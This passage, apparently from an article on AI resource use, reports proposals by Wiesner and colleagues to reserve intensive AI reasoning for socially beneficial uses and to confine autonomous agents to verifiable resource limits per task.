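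Wiesner and colleagues also suggest reserving the most intensive reasoning for uses with a clear social benefit, such as cancer research, and restricting it for holiday planning or personalised advertising. Someone would have to judge the value of each use, which a cap or a tax would not require. More practically, they suggest software that lets autonomous systems train and test themselves only within a verifiable resource limit. If the limit applied to a whole task, it would cover every copy of an agent and every tool the agent used.
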